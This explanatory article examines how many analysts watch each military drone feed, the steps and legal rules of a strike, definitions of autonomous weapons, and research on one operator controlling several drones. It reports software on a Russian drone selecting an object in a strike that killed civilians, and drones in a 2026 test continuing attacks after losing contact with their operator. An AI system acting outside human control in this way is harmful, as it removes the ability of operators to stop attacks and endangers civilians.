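# How many analysts watch each drone feed, and does the risk to civilians limit autonomous strikes?

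## What is a drone feed, and where do people decide in a strike?

A drone feed is the live video from one camera on an unmanned aircraft. Armed forces use it to follow people and vehicles, protect their own troops and look for targets. Traditionally, analysts watch the video as it arrives, work out what it shows and tell the unit that needs to know. Many of the aircraft also carry missiles, and a strike involves the analysts, the aircrew, the targeting staff and the commander who approves the attack. People disagree about how many analysts each feed needs, and about whether human checks and the fear of killing civilians limit the use of weapons that choose their own targets.

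### From the camera to the unit on the ground

The Reaper (MQ-9) is the US Air Force's main armed drone. Like its predecessor, the Predator (MQ-1), it carries a swivelling ball containing daylight and infrared cameras and lasers. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, a pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, while a second crew member operates the sensors and guides the weapons. The *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada adds a mission coordinator "when required". These people may sit on the other side of the world from their aircraft. *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), by the US research institution RAND, describes a separate team near the battlefield that maintains the aircraft and handles take-off and landing.

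People other than the aircrew also see the video. Air & Space Magazine's *The Intel Net*, an account of a visit to the ground station at Langley in Virginia, describes how the signal travels by satellite and by fibre-optic cable along the ocean floor, through relay points such as Ramstein in Germany. Within seconds it reaches the Distributed Common Ground System, the Air Force's worldwide network of centres that turn raw sensor data into intelligence. Staff in an operations room at Langley direct each stream to the right centre, and they can send it elsewhere if a tornado or a digging accident puts that centre out of action.

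A feed ends with the exploitation crew, the people on shift who watch it, interpret it and report to the unit it supports ("exploitation" is the military word for this kind of analysis). RAND found at least three roles in a crew. One analyst watches the screen without a break, another communicates with the pilot, the sensor operator and the supported unit, and a supervisor oversees them. The analysts communicate mostly by typing in classified chat rooms, where they discuss what they see with the aircrew, the air operations centre and the eventual users of the intelligence. They then add written notes to still images and stretches of video. The sensor operator points the camera where the supported unit needs it, and that unit's commander is usually an officer on the ground.

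Much of this work is waiting. In *Flexibility Versus Expertise* (2017), a staff-college paper, Air Force major Jennifer Hollock explained that a drone on a "pattern of life" mission can circle one place for a whole shift while nothing of note happens. The same job can also mean supporting troops under fire or following a fleeing car. Hollock also wrote that before the pilot of an armed drone uses a weapon, the analysts must warn of any risk to civilians and any possible violation of the law of war.

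### Narrow and wide views

Most feeds are full-motion video, meaning video at television-like frame rates from a camera with a narrow view. RAND put the minimum at 24 frames per second, roughly the point at which movement looks fluid, and the Predator and Reaper cameras delivered 30. Airmen compare the view to looking through a soda straw. At useful resolution it covers only tens or hundreds of square metres, so a crew following a man down one lane cannot see who is coming up the next.

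Wide-area motion imagery covers a larger area than full-motion video, but at a lower frame rate. Gorgon Stare, a sensor that the Air Force began to deploy on the Reaper in 2011, covered several square kilometres at once at 2 frames per second. At that rate, a car doing 50 kilometres an hour moves about seven metres between frames, compared with less than half a metre in full-motion video. Gorgon Stare's planned successor used a 1.8-gigapixel camera called ARGUS, which could potentially cover more than 100 square kilometres at an estimated 5 to 15 frames per second.

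No single screen can show a wide-area sensor's image at full resolution, and at the time of RAND's report the Air Force could not practically send the whole image home live. The plan was to cut out smaller moving windows, or "video chips", each about as large as an ordinary Reaper view, and send them to analysts and to receivers that ground troops carry. Gorgon Stare could supply ten or more chips and ARGUS perhaps 65. This affects any count of analysts per feed because the Air Force plans in orbits, or combat air patrols, in which several aircraft take turns watching one place around the clock. An orbit yields one view with a narrow-view camera but dozens with a wide-area sensor, and RAND warned that a chip does not necessarily need the same crew as a conventional feed.

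### The legal rules

Three rules of the law of war, all in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, bear on every strike. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the harm would be excessive.

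### The steps of a strike

Suppose a Reaper is watching a rural road. A pickup truck stops beside a walled farm, and two men unload a long tube that might be a mortar.

The U.S. Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), sets out six steps for handling targets that appear during an operation: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. When planners have chosen a target in advance, much of the checking and approval happens earlier, and the six steps are used to confirm that those decisions still hold. The U.S. Air Force has since revised its own targeting publication to include updates to JP 3-60, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

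The first step is detection. The analyst watching the screen may detect the tube first, but so may the sensor operator, a foot patrol or another aircraft. At this point the truck is only an "emerging target". The staff can treat it as a potential target, keep looking, drop it, or put it on the no-strike list.

The next step is positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the thing or person to be attacked is a lawful target. The sensor operator zooms in, the analysts study the tube and the men's behaviour, and other intelligence may help. In the doctrine, visual recognition is one of several methods, along with electronic surveillance and the transponder systems that tell friend from foe. If the tube is an irrigation pipe, the process stops here. If it is a mortar, the crew must locate it accurately enough for a weapon to hit it. They must then keep the truck in view, because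 they may not be able to pick it out again if it drives into a village full of similar trucks.

Targeting specialists then match weapons to the target and estimate the harm each would cause to civilians. The estimate has to include anyone behind the farm wall, and the exploitation crew may be the only people who saw a family go in that morning.

A commander decides whether to approve the strike, using the casualty estimate to judge proportionality. Under JP 3-60, the decision must not rest on that estimate alone or be purely mechanical. If concerns about civilian harm exceed the limits set for the theatre of war, the request goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

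Once the order reaches the aircrew, the pilot releases the missile and the sensor operator guides it, typically by holding a laser on the truck until impact. The analysts are still watching and should speak up at once if they see, for example, a child on a bicycle at the edge of the frame. Afterwards, the crew keeps the camera on the scene while they assess and report the damage, and the staff may recommend a second strike.

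The sequence sometimes involves fewer people. JP 3-60 allows a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons to carry out all six steps, with much less coordination.

### Watching, verifying and authorising

Human oversight of a strike involves at least three separate jobs, so adding staff would not necessarily speed it up. Watching a feed takes unbroken attention over hours and gives the watcher no authority to order anything. Verifying a target means judging one object at one moment, and the judgement may rely on evidence that never appeared in the video. Authorising force requires command authority, and the person who holds it may not have watched the feed. U.S. Department of Defense doctrine similarly separates the find, fix, track and assess steps, which draw heavily on surveillance resources, from the target and engage steps, which draw on labour, forces and decision-making.

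A shortage in one job doesn't necessarily limit the others. If a ground station has too few analysts, some video will go unwatched and some mortar teams will escape notice, but a commander can still approve a strike on a truck that a patrol has identified from a hilltop. Doubling the number of analysts also wouldn't shorten the wait for an answer from the Secretary of Defense.

The jobs do depend on each other for information. If an overstretched crew missed the family that entered the farm, the estimate of civilian harm would be too low and the strike would be easier to approve. The shortage of analysts would then make strikes more harmful to civilians without reducing their number.

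### Software that proposes and weapons that choose

Software can take over parts of this chain, and which parts it takes over matters for law and policy. A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets but does not fire. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urges US commands to copy the practice of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where soldiers and software engineers develop such systems together. In the pickup truck example, the software would scan the feed, mark the tube as a probable mortar and put the truck on a list. An analyst would check it, a commander would approve the strike and a pilot would fire.

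The definitions for weapons come from the U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do other things by itself, such as tracking targets, pointing out targets to the operator, timing the shot and homing in. Here the operator would mark the truck on a screen and launch a missile that follows it with its own seeker, even if the driver pulls away.

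An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. For example, an operator might send an armed drone to patrol ten kilometres of road for an hour, with instructions to attack any vehicle carrying a mortar. If the drone then attacked a truck, no person would have seen that truck or decided to hit it.

The boundary between the last two cases depends on how narrowly the operator has chosen the target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon that searches for any tank of that model is therefore autonomous, however carefully someone wrote its instructions. Real cases can be harder to classify. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) recounts a Russian drone strike of July 2026 that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia,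 Ukraine. Investigators concluded that human operators had directed the drone to the station and that its onboard software then selected a specific object there, probably the propane tanks. Whether people or software selected the target therefore depends on whether the target was the station or the tanks.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article, points out that the usual definition of autonomous weapons covers systems that have existed for decades. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the original 2012 US directive, gives the examples of the Navy's Aegis ships and the Army's Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he notes that both have several modes with different degrees of autonomy. The same equipment can therefore fall under different definitions depending on its mode, which is one reason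 the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* calls the Pentagon's definitions imprecise.

People often describe these arrangements by the position of the human. With a human in the loop, a person must start each attack, as with the homing missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The directive uses neither phrase, but its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, whose operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, is close to the second. Outlook India cautions that the loop terms are not agreed legal categories, and that human control depends on the weapon's design, how a force deploys it and whether anyone can step in before it strikes. A supervisor of the drone on the farm road could save an innocent driver only if the data link held, the picture arrived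 in time and somebody was looking at it.

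## How many analysts watch each drone feed?

At least one analyst watches each conventional drone feed at all times, usually as part of an exploitation crew of three or four. To staff the crew day and night, the US Air Force planned on about 30 video analysts for each orbit. These numbers date from 2010 to 2015. The Air Force has since stopped assigning crews to particular aircraft, and no newer Air Force figure per feed appears to be public.

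Other published figures run as high as 192 people for a single orbit. They mostly agree with one another once it is clear who is in them. Some include only the people on shift, while others include everyone needed to fill the seats around the clock. RAND's 2012 report contains the whole range:

| People per feed | Who they are | On shift, or whole staff? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The analyst who must keep looking at the screen | On shift |
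| 3 or 4 | The exploitation crew that larger ground stations usually had | On shift |
| 7 | The official exploitation crew | On shift |
| 30 | All the video analysts for one orbit | Whole staff |
| 84 | Everyone in the intelligence network who supports one orbit | Whole staff |
| 192 | Those 84 plus the aircrew, mechanics and administrators | Whole staff |

### The people on shift

The official crew of seven consisted mainly of imagery analysts. Up to three of them could watch the same screen, but ground stations usually assigned two. RAND found that crews rarely, if ever, reached seven. Many people defended the official number anyway, because it gave the stations spare staff for bursts of activity.

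RAND suggested 3.5 people as a fair average for the real crews. The average includes half a person because some stations let one supervisor oversee several feeds. At a station in Indiana, one mission commander oversaw four. Crew sizes also changed over time, because the agency in charge of Air Force intelligence regularly negotiated them with each station's director of operations, based on how many missions the station had and how many people were available.

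A 1996 Air Force plan for the Predator called for a larger crew, with a shift supervisor and up to seven imagery analysts, including one to narrate the video, one to run a database and as many as five to interpret the pictures.

A later account from inside a ground station matches RAND's observations. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (July 2015), a contractor at Hurlburt Field in Florida described crews of three or four people who supported special operations forces. One analyst watched the video, a "screener" decided what to type into the chat channel that the aircrew read, and a geospatial analyst compared the picture with other data. The contractor thought that regular Air Force crews were much larger, which was true on paper, but RAND's figures suggest that they were about the same size in practice.

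The contractor and his colleagues worked 12-hour shifts, and anyone who wanted a bathroom break had to persuade a colleague to take over the screen. So even a feed watched by one person needs a second qualified person nearby.

Counts of analysts leave out most of the people watching a target. The aircrew and troops on the ground may be watching the same video, and the mission coordinator makes sure that the pilot and sensor operator don't miss anything important in the chat. Charles Blanchard, the Air Force's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, told the Bureau that many people are usually watching one target.

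Commercial security firms use fewer people by having each guard watch several screens. RAND advised the Air Force not to do the same for video that needs live monitoring, because people in experiments missed more when they divided their attention.

### From seats to people

An orbit runs for 168 hours a week. If an analyst works 40 hours a week, it takes 4.2 analysts to keep one seat occupied. Seven seats take 29.4 analysts, which is close to the official 30. Stations actually used an average of 3.5 seats, which would take about 15 analysts.

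This estimate matches the official figure of 30 a little too closely, because it assumes analysts work 40 hours every week of the year, while the official figure is supposed to allow for holidays and illness. If each analyst were away for six weeks a year, one seat would take about 4.7 people and a crew of seven would take 33. Longer hours lower the total. With 12-hour shifts, each seat has 14 shifts a week, which four people can cover if they average three and a half shifts each, so a crew of seven would take 28.

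The Air Force allowed far more people per seat for its aircrews. Norton (2016) reported in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* that the Air Force assigned ten pilots and ten sensor operators to each Predator or Reaper orbit. If one of each is at the controls around the clock, each person averages less than 17 hours a week there. The rest of their time has to cover days off, leave, administrative duties and professional education. Norton, an Air Force officer who wrote the study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, added that an Air Force staffing review reportedly agreed with crews who said even ten was too few.

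A seven-seat exploitation crew would need 70 analysts instead of 30 if each seat required ten people. The ratio of analysts to feeds depends on the other work a force gives its analysts and on how many it wants watching the screen at once.

The conversion also helps to explain a figure from General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He said in a speech that he needed 19 analysts to process the video from one Predator (Washington Times, 2010). That is far too many for a single shift but well below the official 30. At 4.2 people per seat, 19 analysts would fill four or five seats around the clock, so Cartwright was probably describing the whole staff behind a crew only slightly larger than the ones RAND observed.

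### Who the 192 people are

RAND took its total from Air Force figures of 2010 and 2011. It breaks down as follows:

- **The aircrew's base, usually in the United States (49 people):** ten pilots, ten sensor operators, five mission coordinators, eight maintenance workers, two leaders and 14 administrative staff.
- **The launch and recovery team near the battlefield (59 people):** three pilots, three sensor operators and 53 maintenance workers.
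- **The intelligence network (84 people):** 30 video analysts, 23 signals intelligence analysts, 14 maintenance workers and 17 other support staff.

Only 53 of the 84 people in the intelligence network are analysts, and 23 of those work on intercepted signals instead of video. The figure of 192 overstates how many people watch a drone feed because it includes 53 people who maintain the aircraft at the airfield near the battlefield.

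The figure of 192 is also a maximum, because it assumes an orbit shares no staff with other orbits. A second orbit from the same airfield adds at most half as many mechanics as the first, and exploitation crews in the same building can share support staff. When the Air Force was stretched, it could also cut the pilots and sensor operators at the home base from ten of each to seven. Multiplying 192 by the number of orbits would therefore overstate the size of the force.

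The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area*, a July 2015 graphic, also shows 30 people on the video crew, but it shows 12 people in signals intelligence instead of RAND's 23, and ten mission coordinators instead of five. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, an undated news item, puts the total for a Predator or Reaper orbit at about 170.

According to the same item, an orbit of the Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone, takes about 260 people, including some 160 imagery analysts. That is more than five times the number of video analysts for a Reaper, but Hollock explained that Global Hawk analysts study still pictures one at a time, look up the history of the place and build a detailed product for whoever requested it. The figure of 160 therefore doesn't show how many people watch a video feed.

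Even the figure of 192 leaves out some contributors. In *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, an undated Air Force article, Clausen counted more than 30 career fields supporting the 60 orbits the service then flew each day. They include the weather forecasters who decide whether the aircraft can fly safely and the intelligence staff who brief the crew before a mission.

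Counts of airmen can also miss the civilians who do this work. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2015 that about one in ten people in the Air Force's exploitation work was a government civilian or a contractor. In 2011, a single contract for the Air Force's special operations command required a company to supply 187 analysts.

### Checking the figures against the total workforce

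Dividing the whole workforce by the number of feeds gives a rough check on these figures. RAND cited an Air Force estimate of 4,750 exploitation staff for all its drones in the 2011 fiscal year. Predators and Reapers were then supplying fewer than 60 feeds, which works out to at least 79 people per feed. That is close to the official 84, although some of the 4,750 would have worked on the Global Hawk.

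In 2013, Lieutenant General Larry James, then the Air Force's head of intelligence, put the number of analysts across the whole ground network at roughly 6,000 (quoted in *Focusing ISR*, Air Force Magazine, 2013). According to the Associated Press (2013), the wing that runs the network handled 1,600 hours of video a day, equivalent to 67 feeds running nonstop. That works out to about 90 analysts per feed. This overestimates the number of people behind each feed, because the 6,000 also handled still pictures and signals from crewed spy planes and the Global Hawk.

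By 2017, the network had 5,400 people at 27 sites, according to Hollock, and the Air Force's drones were collecting more than 30,000 hours of video a month. That equals at least 41 continuous feeds, or at most about 130 people per feed. The rise from 90 does not prove that more people were watching each feed, because the two estimates take their video hours from different sources, which may not have included the same aircraft. Hollock's total also covers all assigned personnel, while James was speaking of analysts.

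These calculations at least confirm the order of magnitude. Roughly 80 to 130 members of the intelligence network supported each continuous feed, though only one of them had to be watching the screen.

### Small drones in the US Army

The Air Force figures don't apply well to forces that fly smaller drones for shorter periods, because most of the 30 video analysts are there to cover nights, weekends and additional seats. Norton's figures for the US Army, which date from about 2013, show how much staffing can vary. Two soldiers operated the Raven, a small drone that typically flies for an hour or two within 25 kilometres of its unit. A platoon of 27 soldiers flew and repaired four medium-sized drones. A company with ten to twelve Gray Eagles, which are closely related to the Predator, had about 128 people, or 97 without the maintenance staff.

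These soldiers are mainly operators and repairers. Norton deliberately left intelligence analysts out of his study, so we cannot tell from his totals how many analysts supported each Army feed. He noted that for many small drones, one person flies the aircraft and works the camera. A two-person Raven team may have no separate video analyst. Units with larger, satellite-linked Army drones often sent some of the material back to the United States because their field equipment couldn't handle the volume.

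The Army also organised its people differently from the Air Force, which kept most of its aircrews at home and rotated them through shifts all year. An Army drone unit deployed as a whole, along with the ground commander it supported, and had no spare personnel for rotation. Its 128 people work out to between 11 and 13 for each Gray Eagle, but that figure can't be compared with the 192 people behind an Air Force orbit, because an orbit takes several aircraft.

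### The 100,000 analysts

Wide-area sensors could require far more analysts because their images can be divided into many views. If each view needed the standard 30 video analysts, an orbit would need 300 for the ten views of Gorgon Stare and 1,950 for the 65 views of ARGUS.

In his 2010 speech, Cartwright gave a figure very close to the one for ARGUS, saying that a single Predator with next-generation sensors would require 2,000 analysts. The Washington Times did not report how he calculated this, but he spoke of following "scores of targets" from one sensor, which suggests a similar multiplication.

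RAND calculated how many analysts the whole fleet would need. The Air Force expected its drones to supply the equivalent of about 3,900 narrow views by 2015. That is what 65 orbits would produce with 60 views each, so the figure assumes that wide-area sensors would spread through most of the fleet. At 30 analysts per view, 3,900 views would require 117,000 people, or about a third of the active-duty Air Force.

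RAND made this calculation to show that the method was absurd. It called the result a fictitious "scare number" and pointed out that using actual crew sizes, instead of the official seven, would cut it roughly in half. Even 58,500 video analysts would not have been feasible.

Air Force leaders nevertheless repeated something close to the original figure as a forecast. James said in March 2013 that the service would need over 100,000 analysts by about 2015. An unnamed official told Air Force Magazine that, according to RAND, the service would need 110,000 new people unless it improved its software and changed how it worked. James ruled out recruiting that many people, saying "We're not going to do that because we don't have those people," and used the number to argue for other solutions.

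Comparing 6,000 with 100,000 also exaggerates the gap. The 6,000 were actual staff who worked on every kind of intelligence in the network. The 100,000, if it came from RAND's calculation, was a hypothetical staff for video alone, based on full crews, which the Air Force did not provide even for its existing feeds.

### Why the Air Force never hired them

Hollock puts the workforce at 5,400 people in 2017, so it did not grow toward 100,000 and may even have shrunk. This is partly because the sensors did not spread as planned. According to Air Force Magazine, only a few Reapers carried Gorgon Stare by late 2013, and the Air Force had put some of the project's funding on hold. The magazine also cited an official who suggested that the service might spend its research money on other tools.

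The projection also assumed that every view would get its own crew, but RAND wrote in 2012 that the Air Force had not yet decided how to staff the views from wide-area sensors. The Air Force's plans at the time involved small teams near the battlefield.

The Air Force would have needed a third of its people only if somebody had to watch all the video live. RAND proposed that supervisors choose which video needed immediate attention. Analysts could go through the rest later, mostly in fast-forward. RAND also recommended that planners base staffing on the questions commanders needed answered, not on the number of views.

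Most wide-area imagery went unexamined. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to automate video analysis. In November 2017, he said that about 20 analysts worked around the clock on the data from one wide-area sensor and could analyze only 6 to 12 percent of it, according to Aviation Today.

If the remaining data took the same effort, examining all of it would require about 170 to 330 analysts. Shanahan did not make clear whether the 20 analysts were the total staff or the number on duty at once. If they were all on duty at once, complete coverage would require a total staff of roughly 700 to 1,400. Both ranges are below Cartwright's 2,000, though the two generals may have meant different sensors.

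Complete coverage may not be worth that effort, since much of a wide-area image shows nothing of military interest. Noah Shachtman, who edited a national security blog at Wired, told The Washington Times in 2010 that 90 percent of the footage would be useless, but that nobody could tell in advance which 10 percent would matter.

Conventional feeds got much closer attention. In a January talk covered in an undated C4ISRNET article, an Air Force official, Gifford, compared the network to a football fan who watches every match from beginning to end. He said the number of sensors kept growing while the capacity to analyse their output did not. Shanahan said in another undated C4ISRNET article that, for the first time he could remember, the military was shorter of capacity to analyse intelligence than of aircraft.

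The main result of the shortage was therefore unexamined imagery. The Air Force kept roughly the same number of analysts, had them watch the narrow feeds continuously, and accepted that most of the wide-area data would go unused.

### Teams without a feed of their own

RAND's alternative to fixed crews was a single team that handles all the aircraft over one area and changes size during the day. Its example is an imaginary 24-hour operation in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At midnight, with one Reaper overhead, the team has five people, only one of whom watches video. By noon it has ten. Four analysts each follow one source: the Reaper's own video, radar reports from a Global Hawk, and two views cut from a Gorgon Stare image. Three others communicate with the troops, one searches for useful intelligence from elsewhere, and two supervise.

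Each video view in this scenario still has its own watcher, but the other crew members are shared, so the team needs fewer people. Official crews of seven would have put 21 people on the three video views alone, while RAND's team of ten covered those views and the radar.

The Air Force later moved in a similar direction. According to Carriere's *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components*, it began replacing crews tied to one aircraft with "analysis and exploitation teams" in 2019 and completed the change in 2025. Each team works on a problem using whatever data may help, including satellite data. Lieutenant Colonel Paul Stump, one of the officers responsible, said that under the old system an analyst could see the answer in a public source but still had to report on what the Reaper had collected.

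Air Combat Command's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025), a fact sheet current as of 18 December 2025, confirms that the network's sites now consist of these teams. It gives no headcount or number of analysts per feed. A headcount alone would not give the ratio, because the same analysts now divide their time among drone video, satellite data and other sources, and the share they spend on any one feed can change from day to day.

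## Can one person watch or control several drones at once?

One person can control several drones if they mostly fly themselves. In tests reported in 2026, single operators controlled three to fifteen drones, and Chinese state television showed a system said to manage 96. Watching several live feeds is harder, because people miss more when they divide their attention between screens.

### One pair of eyes per screen

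The Air Force and the security industry make opposite trade-offs. A town council can buy dozens of cheap cameras and accept that its guards will miss some of what happens. Drone video costs far more to collect. RAND cited a price of $53.5 million for a set of four Reapers and their sensors. If the video covers troops under fire, missing a gunman can also get someone killed. The Air Force therefore had one analyst watch each screen continuously, even on quiet missions.

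RAND compared this rule with experiments on prison cameras from the early 1970s. After several escapes from the maximum-security wings of British prisons, the Home Office introduced cameras to monitor the grounds. A. H. Tickner, E. C. Poulton and colleagues then studied how many screens a guard could follow. They staged footage inside and outside a prison, mostly of ordinary activity such as prisoners doing maintenance work. At random moments something suspicious happened, such as a prisoner starting to run or stopping to study an outer wall. The test subjects knew only some of the kinds of incident to expect, and pressed a button whenever they thought they saw one.

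With one screen, every viewer caught every incident and raised about five false alarms in an hour. With four or nine screens, viewers caught 83 to 84 percent of the incidents and raised more false alarms. With 16 screens, they caught 64 percent or less. They were most likely to miss brief incidents and those on screens at the edge of the display. The researchers advised that a person should watch only one screen if missing an incident is unacceptable.

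Attention also faded with time, and the best viewing period was about an hour. When the researchers doubled it, detection fell from 71 percent to 62 percent in the second hour. Halving it had no measurable benefit. These viewers were probably watching several screens, since people with one screen missed nothing, so the result doesn't show how quickly someone tires when watching a single feed. It is still a reason to rotate analysts during a 12-hour shift, which is easier with a crew of three or four than with one person.

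Camera operators gave similar answers in a 1996 survey of 20 British town-centre systems. They preferred to monitor one to four screens for 30 to 90 minutes at a time. They found larger banks of screens useful for an overview, but not for picking out detail.

The prison experiments are good evidence that people miss sudden events when they divide their attention, but we can't use them to estimate the miss rate for drone feeds. A prison guard sees the same yard every day through fixed cameras, whereas a drone's camera moves, often over ground the analyst has never seen before. The experiments also included enough incidents per hour to measure detection, but a drone analyst may see nothing of interest for a whole shift, and people tend to miss more when targets are rare. On the other hand, drone analysts are trained, and others are often watching the same video.

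The viewers also only had to notice that a man was running, which is easier than deciding whether a tube is a mortar or an irrigation pipe. Their perfect score with one screen therefore doesn't show how accurately an analyst can identify a target.

RAND thought the Air Force might eventually relax its rule for feeds that are not urgent. The sensor operator and the supported unit's intelligence staff can also see the video, and between them they might cover it without a dedicated analyst. At least one ground station, however, was adding a second check. In Kansas, a large wall display showed the feed 20 to 30 seconds late, delayed by a TiVo box, so that when one analyst called out an incident, a colleague could look up and check it.

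### How many drones one operator can control

Controlling a drone takes attention in bursts. An operator can give one aircraft a route, turn to another, and return when the first needs new instructions. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used this pattern to estimate "fan-out", the number of robots that one person can operate effectively:

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

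Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots one operator can handle is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the robot the operator is dealing with. If a drone can fly for ten minutes unattended and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle 11 drones.

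The formula also helps explain the difference between controlling and watching. If somebody must watch a feed continuously, its neglect time is zero and its fan-out is one, however well the aircraft flies itself.

Olsen and Goodrich warned that the two times are not fixed. The operator has to remember what each robot is doing, so every interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows. A high fan-out isn't always useful, since slowing a robot down lets its operator ignore it for longer but may delay the job.

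The original formula assumes that the operator responds as soon as a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a drone spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another drone or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

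In a test of the effect, 12 people, most of them military personnel or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone that needed attention. The drone first waited an average of 35 seconds if the operator was busy with another drone, or 263.7 seconds if the operator hadn't noticed the problem. When Cummings and Mitchell included these waits, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by 36 to 67 percent. Even with the most automated version, which gave the operator only a veto, the number fell by 36 percent.

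One of the other versions highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones and could not effectively control even the four they had. The exact times should not be applied to real missions, because only three people used each version and the simulation ran several times faster than a real strike.

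This invented example shows how a target check affects the result. Each drone can fly unattended for ten minutes, and when there are delays, they add two minutes to each interaction.

| What the operator does each time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a routine instruction | 1 minute | None | 11 |
| Gives a routine instruction, with delays | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 4.3 |
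| Checks a target | 4 minutes | None | 3.5 |
| Checks a target, with delays | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2.7 |

With realistic delays, the operator could run four drones on routine work, but only two if every interaction included a four-minute target check. If only one interaction in ten included a check, the average interaction would take 1.3 minutes and the operator could still run four drones. However, the other three drones would get no help during each check, and a second possible target would have to wait. Verifying targets therefore restricts an operator most when many targets appear at once.

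A separate analyst could do the checking, which would free the operator to control more drones, but the checking would still require a person.

Newer research suggests that even these estimates may be too high. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguished between how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap, the fewer robots the operator manages. In their experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots an operator could manage.

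Operators can also save time by commanding drones as a group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that sending one command to many robots spreads the interaction time among them. A one-minute instruction to ten drones takes six seconds per drone. Older models assume that the operator deals with one robot at a time, according to the dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), so they don't capture this saving well. One target check can also cover all ten drones if they attack the same object, but the operator has to make ten checks if they attack ten different objects.

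### What operators decided in recent tests

Drones have usually had at least one operator each. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, the US military research agency DARPA described this as the norm for military drones in 2019. DARPA had already shown an alternative in its CODE programme, where one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. US civil rules still forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

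The most detailed recent measurements come from an unarmed task, inspecting buildings. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. The drones chose their own paths and avoided collisions. The pilots decided when to relaunch a drone after charging, change its route, or take over by hand, for instance after it lost its GPS position.

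The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. On questions about the drones' condition, the average score fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Larger fleets still did more work in total, with about 198 inspection points for five drones, 382 for ten and 482 for fifteen, calculated by multiplying the average output per drone by the fleet size.

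The pilots coped with the larger fleets by intervening less. One said that with 15 drones he had no capacity left to improve the plan and focused on keeping the aircraft safe. Another called five drones comfortable and ten a stretch, adding "15 I only do in a simulator". An inspection company might accept this loss of awareness to work faster. The same loss would be more dangerous with armed drones, because their supervisor might have only seconds to stop an attack.

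Operators made very different kinds of decisions in the tests of armed drones. In a US Army exercise described by the software company Auterion, an operator found four light vehicles and marked each one on a screen. The drones then flew to the vehicles and carried out simulated attacks without further instructions. Because the operator had chosen every target, the drones counted as semi-autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition. Soldiers with no piloting experience could fly the swarm after two hours of training.

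The Russian state company Rostec tested ten attack drones under one operator, according to Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công*, a Vietnamese news report. One drone found a target and sent its coordinates to the others. The operator confirmed the target, and the whole group attacked it. This operator had only one target to check, while the operator in the American exercise had four, so the number of drones is a poor measure of how many decisions a person has to make.

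One operator used three drones to destroy three separate targets in a live-fire test in Florida on 13 January 2026 (date from Janes, 2026). Auterion, which supplied the software, called it the first test of its kind with small, expendable drones. The operator assigned mission objectives, while the software handled navigation, kept the drones out of each other's way and guided them to impact, according to The Defense Post's *Auterion Tests One-to-Many Strike With Combat Drone Swarm*. How much the software decided depends on how narrowly the operator defined each objective. The operator could not call off a drone's attack after losing contact with it, because each drone would then continue its task, according to Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), a Polish news report.

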